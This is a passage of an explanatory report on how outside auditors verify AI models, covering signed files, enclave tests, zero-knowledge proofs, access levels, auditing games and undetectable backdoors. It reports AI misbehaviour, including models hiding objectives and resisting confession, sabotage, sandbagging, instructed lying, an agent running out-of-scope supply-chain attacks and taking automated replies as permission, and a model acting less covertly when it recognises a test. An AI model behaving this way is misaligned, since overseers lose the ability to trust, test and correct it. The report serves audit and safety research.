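1. The developer hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
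2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key.
3. It can also enter the signature in a public log that nobody can delete from. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, developers can watch this log for signatures that somebody else has made in their name.
4. The purchaser hashes the files it received, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

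Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards can add up to 53%. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, report that a separate pass over a 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes on an ordinary processor.

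The purchaser still has to assume that the developer has kept its private key safe and that nobody changes the files between the check and their use. The purchaser also needs to know which files the signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign only some files, such as the weights. Somebody can then alter the model's behavior by changing the templates that format each prompt, and the signature will still be valid. Signing the whole release prevents this. A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer can also sign a model that has a backdoor.

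Many people also run a compressed copy of a model instead of the signed original. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, and often someone other than the developer does it. The developer's signature doesn't cover the result. An auditor can check such a copy by repeating the compression and comparing hashes, but this requires a complete record of how the copy was made.

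Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for such records in 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None was complete. This partly reflects the file format, which has no field for compiler and processor settings, so the result was more or less certain. Their attempt to rebuild the files from four collections is more informative. Using the published details, they reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit version. After they added two missing settings, seven of the eight files they were trying to rebuild matched the originals to the last bit on one common type of processor. A mismatch in a rebuilt file may therefore come from an unrecorded setting rather than tampering.

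A bill of materials lists other components as well as the model, and is most useful if it gives a version and a hash for each. If researchers find a flaw in a tokenizer, a hospital can search the list for its triage assistant to see whether it is affected. Keeping the list up to date accounts for most of the cost, and the hospital has to trust the supplier to list everything. The list also doesn't explain how the components were combined. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined, including one for AI bills of materials, required suppliers to link the calibration data used to guide quantization to the resulting file.

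### Tests in attested hardware

A signed file doesn't show which model produced a test score. To prove that, the parties can run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the enclave uses this key to sign a hash of the software it is running. The signed statement is called an attestation.

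Enclaves can also keep the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions secret from the other side. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report what they believe is the first test of a leading developer's proprietary model on another organisation's secret questions in which neither side saw the other's material. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) judged the answers. The method has five steps:

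1. One party starts an enclave with software that both have agreed on. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special control.
2. Each party asks for an attestation. It checks that the manufacturer's signature is genuine, that the statement is fresh, and that the hash matches the agreed software.
3. The developer sends its encrypted model into the enclave, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
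4. Each party approves the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

The pilot fell short of this in important ways. Google could not rewrite Gemini's software to use only open functions, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI accepted this limitation. The guarantee normally depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding. Here the cloud provider was Google, whose model was under test, and Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google for part of what the enclave was supposed to prove. The paper describes the method but gives no scores, and half of its 30 authors work at Google.

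Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend the idea to the model's later use. Their enclave publishes the result in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. When a customer uses the model, a second enclave loads it only if its hash matches the published one, and attaches an attestation to each answer. A hospital could then check that the model it is using is the one the auditor tested.

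Their prototype ran a quantized version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors and was expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. That is 2.2 times and nearly 50 times as much. (The paper's own figure of 21.7 times matches the gap between the two set-ups without an enclave.)

Newer graphics processors can take part in an enclave, so the protection slows the work much less. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a large model ran about 1.5% slower on four B200 processors and about 3% slower on eight. With standard software not adjusted for enclaves, the slowdown could reach 30% to 40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai. They did not test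 security or include the time that attestation and start-up take.

The overhead also depends on how the auditor works. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on Nvidia's older H200, the overhead was high for small batches of short prompts and fell as the batches and prompts grew. A human red team that types one prompt at a time may therefore face an overhead above 3%. Even so, Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles to such tests than computing costs.

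The remaining weakness is the hardware. Anyone who obtains the secret key may be able to forge an attestation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks from 2025 that extract secrets from enclaves, both requiring physical access to the machine. Preventing them would require new processor designs, and the paper considers waiting for these unrealistic. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported extracting the root secret from one older generation of AMD processors with software alone.

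An auditor should therefore ask who has physical access to the machine, and be wary of an enclave on the developer's own premises. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the secret questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, and it doesn't depend on trusted hardware. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe how this works for a language model:

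1. The developer publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. It fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The auditor sends a prompt.
3. The developer returns an answer and a proof.
4. The auditor runs a check that accepts the proof only if weights matching the commitment would give that answer with that architecture.

An auditor could test a model thoroughly once, keep the commitment to its weights, and later demand proofs for a random sample of the answers customers received. If the proofs verify against that commitment, those answers came from the weights the auditor tested.

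Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and 2.4 seconds to check it. The proof was only 183 kilobytes. For a slightly larger model, *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. That estimate multiplies the time for a single step by 2,000. Some systems produce one proof for a whole exchange, which should take less time.

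Researchers are looking for faster methods. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes one that takes milliseconds, but it gives up the usual cryptographic assumptions, so its guarantee is weaker. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof by model layer so that many machines can produce the pieces at once. An auditor can save time by checking only some layers, but then loses the full guarantee. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered such proofs as a product. It concludes that the method needs more research and development before anyone can use it on frontier models.

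Gong and colleagues also show that a valid proof does not show how much computing the developer did. A dishonest developer can fill a large architecture with weights that perform only a small model's computation, and the proofs will still pass. This matters most to a customer paying for a large model. An auditor who has tested the committed weights directly already knows how well they perform, whatever their real size. A bigger concern for the auditor is that the proof covers only the model's own calculation, so a developer could remove a filter around the model without affecting the proof.

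### Whether the test was a good one

The table shows which of these methods would expose each of four ways the company could make its sign classifier look more resilient than it is.

| What the company does | Signed files | Outside log | Attested test | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a different model after the test | Yes, if somebody checks the files in the van | No | Yes, if the van's computer also gives attestations | Yes, if the company has to prove later answers |
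| Reports 65% instead of 55% | No | Yes, if the log includes the classifier's answers | Yes, if the enclave does the scoring | Yes, if the auditor scores the proven answers |
| Leaves out a bad run | No | Yes | Only if an outsider counts the runs | Only if an outsider counts the runs |
| Photographs every sign in June sunshine | No | No | No | No |

The last row is the main objection to spending much effort on provenance. A provenance record can verify how somebody ran a test, but not whether the test was any good. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software ran the Gemini pilot, argues in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* that audits are ultimately about whether people's lives get better or worse, and compares running a model on test data to trying out a drug in a test tube.

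Strong provenance could do some harm. A purchaser who sees a result described as "cryptographically verified" may take this as a verdict on the model. And if the questions stay secret, as they did in the Gemini pilot, outsiders can't judge whether the questions were good.

People can't settle an argument about a test's quality until they agree on what the test was. The auditor can object to the June photographs only if the record shows which photographs the company used. If the company can later claim that it used others, the two sides can't get to the question of the weather. Chouldechova and her colleagues could show that a comparison of two jailbreaks was unfair because they could establish how many responses each method had drawn.

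Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *SoK* that accountability for machine learning in general requires claims of ownership that nobody can forge or deny, and sometimes an arbitrator whom both sides trust. Even when the test questions are secret, such an arbitrator can use a hash to confirm that the questions it sees in private are the ones the test used. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that a customer could use an attestation to show a regulator where an audit fell short.

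The reply is convincing about the need for a record, but it doesn't justify every method of securing one. The outside log in the Hearsay study took about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each record format, and hashing a model takes minutes. A hospital could afford both and still spend nearly all of its budget on better test cases. Attested hardware is worth the trouble mainly when the developer and the evaluator each need to keep information from the other. Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for a test with thousands of long answers.

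## How much access an outside test needs

Enclaves are useful because developers rarely want to hand over their models. An outside tester more often gets an account and a limited number of queries. That is enough to answer some questions, but others require the weights, the training data or a conversation with the engineers. For a few questions, even a complete copy of the finished model may not be enough.

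### The argument against black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object to audits that rely on black-box access alone. When they wrote, every outside audit of a leading proprietary model had been of this kind, as far as the public knew. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter.
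2. Some serious failures appear only on inputs that a tester is unlikely to guess.
3. Testers who have the weights, the training data or the developer's documents can look for such failures in other ways.
4. Developers can grant this access without adding much to the risk of a leak.

They conclude that an audit meant to be rigorous should go beyond queries, and that every audit should state what access it had.

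A model can have too many possible inputs for a tester to try them all. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in the hospital's triage assistant, so that it rates any patient as routine if the doctor's letter contains a certain string of eight random letters. There are $26^8$ such strings, or about 209 billion. A tester who tried a million a day could need about 570 years to find the right one, and no ordinary doctor's letter would contain it by accident.

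The benefit of having the weights is less clear. They help a great deal with image classifiers, because a tester can calculate the most damaging change to the pixels. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by small amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones, and that people write some of the most effective prompts by hand.

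They reply that the two approaches find different failures. White-box searches can produce gibberish-looking strings that no human tester would think of typing. Attackers can build such strings on a model with public weights and try them on a closed one. This has worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a developer can't dismiss white-box attacks just because its customers never see the weights.

Access to a model's internals can also help a tester rule out a failure such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Queries can show that a model flatters conservatives and liberals differently, but they can't easily show that it never does. If a tester couldn't work out a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be better evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The methods for reading activations are still imperfect, as Casper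 and colleagues admit.

Other kinds of access allow other tests. A tester who can fine-tune the model can check whether training on a few examples restores abilities that safety training had suppressed, as someone who stole the weights would try to do. A tester who can query the model and its filters separately can tell which of them refused a request. Access to training data has let researchers find hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets.

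Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more positive about black-box testing. They call it the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself, works the same way on any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They also say its results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong because a developer can change a hosted model after the test. But they agree that some audits need more access, so the disagreement is mostly about which ones.

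### Trade secrets, theft and privacy

Developers have legitimate reasons to refuse access. If a model's weights were stolen, a rival would have the product and a criminal would have a model without safeguards. Documents and code would reveal how the developer trains its models, and logs may contain customers' private conversations. Some developers also deny that auditors would learn much from such access. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

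Refusing white-box access doesn't remove the danger either, because every paying customer can already send a model ordinary queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used such queries to extract training data from models and to copy their abilities.

An auditor can examine a model without taking it away, for example by working in a secure room. OpenMined describes how the US government does this with confidential statistics. Approved researchers enter a building without electronic devices, write their analysis on a secure computer and leave without the results. If the project passes a review, an employee runs the code and sends them the results. Nuclear inspection also depends on site visits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

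A developer can instead build a research interface that runs white-box procedures on its own servers and returns only the results. This is cheaper than hosting testers on site, but testers can investigate only the questions the interface's designers expected. The interface may also reveal more than they intended, because a tester could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a specific request and someone else decides whether to allow it.

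OpenMined proposes a more flexible interface. The auditor downloads a fake version of the model and data, writes the test against it, and submits the code. The developer reads the code and, if it approves, runs it on the real model and data. The auditor learns only the test's result, which also protects customers whose conversations are in the logs.

Contracts can cover much of the remaining risk. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses, common professional standards and laws on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may leak more than auditors would, because rival laboratories regularly recruit them. Developers can also grant access in stages, as in Anthropic's three tiers.

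These arrangements do more to prevent theft than to limit the developer's control over the test. A developer that approves each query can reject awkward ones. Working on site doesn't guarantee full access either. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make a research interface comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. The claim that leaks are manageable is plausible, but it rests on comparisons with other industries rather than on a record of such audits.

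### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the case for black-box access as a minimum, tried to measure how much access helps an auditor. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job on models for which they already know the right answer. They vary how much of the model the probe can see, how many queries it gets and how many parameters it has. The number of parameters represents the auditor's computing power.

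They also try several probe designs and keep the best score for each combination. If $\ell$ is the level of access, $n$ the number of queries and $p$ the size of the probe, this gives a score $P(\ell,n,p)$. All the combinations for which

$$P(\ell,n,p)=c$$

give audits of equal quality, like points at the same height on a contour line. If a line runs from "much access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", the auditor can trade one for the other. If extra access doesn't change the score, the auditor has little reason to fight for it.

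To measure fairness gaps, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes, and the probe saw 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

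This is what one would expect, because the outputs already contain the answer. Suppose the triage assistant rates 50% of men and 40% of women as urgent. An auditor who simply compares 50 men with 50 women has a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{50}}\approx0.19,$$

or 19 points, which hides a gap of 10. With 1,000 of each, the margin falls to about 4 points and the gap is plain. The auditor needs more patients, not the weights.

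**Swapped answers.** In this task, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent, chosen so that the prediction flips but still looks plausible. The probe's performance is measured by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of swapped responses caught against the share of honest ones wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

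When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction, it stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, helped unevenly. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details that later layers discard, which makes a mismatch with the auditor's query easier to notice. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes tests with very few queries. An attested test inside an enclave would deal with this kind of cheating more directly.

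The last task, detecting lies, used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was trained on conversations about true and false statements, in which hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right.

Access to one of the model's hidden layers raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, so adding one layer helped slightly more than using 30 times as much data. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times as large raised its AUROC by at most 0.035.

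The trade-off between deeper access and more transcripts varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access could improve the score much more on Mistral's. Mistral's was also the only model on which extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. If a regulator based an access rule on tests of one model, the rule might be badly wrong for another.

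The high scores also depended on the kind of lie. With full access and the most data, the probe averaged 0.99 on the kind it had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model changes its usual answer when a question touches on harm, it scored about 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model. On average, extra training data made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. They may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for other reasons.

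Even a score of 0.90 would be hard to act on. If 10 in 1,000 replies are lies, a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies will flag 9 lies and 99 honest replies. Only one flag in 12 will be right.

None of the three tasks tested resilience, because nobody attacked the models, damaged their inputs or timed their recovery. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, and the contour maps show the best of 64 runs, which makes the probes look better than they would in a typical run. Researchers can also draw such maps only for models they have full access to, so anyone negotiating access to a closed frontier model has to extrapolate from those.

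The reason access mattered in some tasks and not in others may carry over. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks on the mail assistant is an average of outputs, like the fairness gap, so an auditor who wants a better estimate should probably ask for more attempts before asking for activations. Robust accuracy instead depends on the worst permitted change to each picture. The weights help a tester find that change, and the experiments don't show how many queries it would take to find it without them. When a developer may be disguising its answers, the swapped responses suggest that the auditor needs access to more than the output.

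### Auditing games

Another way to measure the value of access is to hide a known fault in a model and see who finds it. Anthropic researchers ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game, in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit quirks in the system that scored its answers during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong.

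*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team limited to ordinary queries did not.

This result fits the case against black-box audits, but it comes from one game. If access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the weights. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. Repeating it would help, but *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is difficult because people vary in skill and can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

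Researchers have therefore rebuilt the model and tested tools on it without a human contest. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a version of Llama with the same kind of objective. Before they trained it to resist questioning, an automated red team could get it to confess. Afterwards the confession rate was close to zero, even when the red team already knew the secret. Two other black-box techniques, which had extracted some information in the original game, also failed.

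With access to the weights, the researchers could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. They found one feature that became active wherever the model exploited a quirk, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. They already knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

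The much larger *AuditBench* study gives reason to doubt that it would. It covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, only one of which had to be correct.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
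|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the three best black-box tools, one at a time | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but lowered it by about 4 points on models with tougher training against confession. The agent often had useful evidence but missed its meaning. In one case, a tool pointed to the format of programming tests, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

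Deeper access helps only if the auditor can interpret what it reveals. The agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might do better with the same tools. "Black-box" is also a loose term here, because some of the best-performing tools control how the model's reply begins or bypass the chat format, and hosted services don't always allow either. The paper also mentions a game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, where black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

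Testing from outside can be enough for a model that doesn't hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The human auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 test conversations that an automated auditor had produced with the models.

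The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged thousands of scores. The person found the sabotage by reading the worst conversations. He also worked at Anthropic, and the test conversations imitated the company's internal work, where the saboteurs did most of their damage. An outsider who knew nothing about that work might have tested the models on the wrong tasks. To avoid that, the outsider would have needed information about the company, not access to the weights.

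### What no black-box test can detect

A better tester might find the faults in the games, but cryptography makes it possible to build faults that no practical black-box test can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

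"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. Without the signing key, a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures in a realistic amount of time, which is the same assumption that protects signed model files. Even a tester who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one. But the guarantee covers only testers who are limited to sending queries, and someone who read the weights might notice the added signature check.

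Their other main result is that, for two simple kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can detect it, even one with access to the weights and all the training data. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. It doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a large language model, and the researchers leave open which other training methods are vulnerable.

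The result also limits certification. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored copy that no efficient test can tell from a real one. For every input, some small change makes the copy misclassify it. An efficient certifier must reject the copy, so it must also reject the robust classifier, because it can't tell them apart.

White-box access to the finished model is therefore not enough on its own. The auditor may also need some control over the training, for instance by supplying the random numbers or requiring proof that the trainer generated them properly. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider adding random noise to each input before classification. This can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows the rough size of the input changes that trigger it.

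Most attackers have less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that reach the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the triggers about as accurately, so the attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

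Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender. The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model, knows the training procedure and has a representative set of labelled triggers. Such a set is difficult to collect because a well-hidden backdoor gives the defender few examples. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing the rule behind a backdoor rather than detecting that a model has one.

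### The least access for each question

An auditor can first decide what question the test should answer, then ask for the least access likely to answer it. Such a request is easier to negotiate than a general demand for white-box access, and if the developer refuses, the auditor knows which claims it must drop.

| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it | What the auditor could still miss |
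|---|---|---|
| Does the triage assistant rate men and women differently on average? | Black-box, with about 1,000 cases per group | Differences that appear only in patients unlike the test cases |
| How often does a fixed set of attacks succeed against the mail assistant? | Black-box, with permission to attack and enough attempts | A better attack |
| Did the model or a filter refuse the request? | Separate access to each part | A later change to either part |
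| How robust is the sign classifier against an attacker who has its weights? | White-box | Harmful changes that the attacks failed to find |
| Does a model tell a kind of lie that the auditor has examples of? | Thousands of labelled replies, or about 100 with one hidden layer | New kinds of lie |
| Did the developer return the model's real answer? | Hidden layers, or an attested test | Faked layers, or a flaw in the enclave |
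| Could a thief restore abilities that safety training suppressed? | Permission to fine-tune | What a more skilled thief could do |
| Were the test cases in the training data? | The training data | Reworded copies of the cases |
| Would anyone notice an attack and restore the service? | Logs, documents and staff, plus a rehearsal | A kind of attack that nobody rehearsed |
| Did a dishonest trainer plant a backdoor? | Oversight of the training, including its random numbers | Tampering that the oversight did not cover |

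## Why a good outside result may not hold for the deployed model

Suppose an auditor gets all the access it asked for, attacks the company's mail assistant and finds that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed. The company then announces that the assistant is resilient. To get from "it passed an outside test" to "the deployed system is resilient", the company has to assume four things:

1. The auditor tested the configuration that the company uses.
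2. The auditor searched hard enough to find the serious failures.
3. The model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work.
4. The test conditions resemble the conditions of use.

A developer can also change a hosted model after the test, but these assumptions can fail even if nobody changes anything.

### Testing with the safeguards off

In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The targets were simulated and outside the scope of the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that should block such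 activity, but the public version of Astra runs with its safeguards on.

The 29.2% figure therefore describes the model without its usual protection. It is relevant if somebody steals the weights, bypasses the classifiers, or runs the model inside the laboratory without them. A test with the classifiers on would be closer to what a customer gets. But a low rate in that test wouldn't show whether the model rarely attacks or the classifiers usually stop it, which matters if the classifiers later fail.

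Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the unprotected model completes an attack, and $b$ the share of those attacks that the safeguards would stop. The rate for the deployed system is then $a(1-b)$. If Astra's safeguards stopped 95% of its attacks and Sol's stopped 70%, the rates would be

$$0.292\times0.05\approx1.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.063\times0.30\approx1.9\%.$$

Astra would look nearly five times worse in the institute's test and slightly better in use. Both values of $b$ are invented, because a test with the classifiers off can't measure them. The real rates could also be higher than the formula gives, since an agent that is blocked may try another route.

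OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Astra's system card describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results may both be right, because OpenAI used its staff's everyday work, which probably offers few occasions for an attack, while the institute drew on earlier incidents to create such occasions. A model can behave better than its predecessor on ordinary tasks and worse when a forbidden shortcut is available. The institute's result should therefore matter more to a company that wants an agent for security work than to one that wants help with spreadsheets.

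The configuration also includes people. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automated reply to use its best judgement, whereas an employee who read the request could have said no. Astra sometimes took the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The same dispute arose in December, after the institute reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended simulated company network. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about what customers can do with the model, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using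 the model and the model taking unauthorised action. An auditor who wants to cover both should test with the safeguards on and off, and publish the two results.

### Time and budgets

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. A failed attempt to elicit an ability, like a failed attack on a classifier, proves much less than a successful one, because a better method or a longer attempt might have worked.

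The December test shows how much the time limit can matter. AISI spent five months building the network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes. By the calculation used for attacks that never succeed, it could then have ruled out only success rates above about 22%, but a careless reader might have concluded that the success rate was zero.

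The older GPT-6 Astra also solved every run it completed, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 42.6 hours. With a one-day limit, at least half of those runs would have failed.

In AISI's earlier simulation "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, several models got up to 100 million tokens per run. They kept making more progress as the budget grew, so even the largest budget didn't show the limit of their abilities.

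| Work | Documented time or budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra | 4 working days, after agreeing to 5 | SecureBio reduced its scope |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | 5 or 10 runs per model at up to 100 million tokens each | Models still progressing as budgets grew |
| AISI's Zero Energy, with GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 | 12 successes |
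| METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI | Six days on site and about $400,000 in free model use | Over 90% of the relevant agents' activity obtained |

At the median price, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in tokens, which is very little compared with the cost of five months of skilled work. Staff and calendar time are probably scarcer than computing power for tests like this. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. According to KPBS, he expects this to get worse.

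Better safeguards make short tests less informative. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the time the institute's red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. But every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

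If a jailbreak used to take ten minutes, a 40-fold increase means nearly seven hours. A red team with four hours to test would break the old model but report that it could not break the new one. The new model is harder to attack, which is a worthwhile improvement. But the purchaser needs to know how long the team tested the model, because a determined attacker can spend a week.

### When the model recognises a test

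A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83 and people reached 0.92, where guessing at random would give 0.5.

A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. Its rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model took fewer such actions when its reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't, so the rate may be higher in deployment.

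Suppose the mail assistant recognises 80% of the auditor's attacks as tests. It obeys the attacker 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 2% of the time when it doesn't. The auditor will measure

$$0.8\times0.1\%+0.2\times2\%=0.48\%,$$

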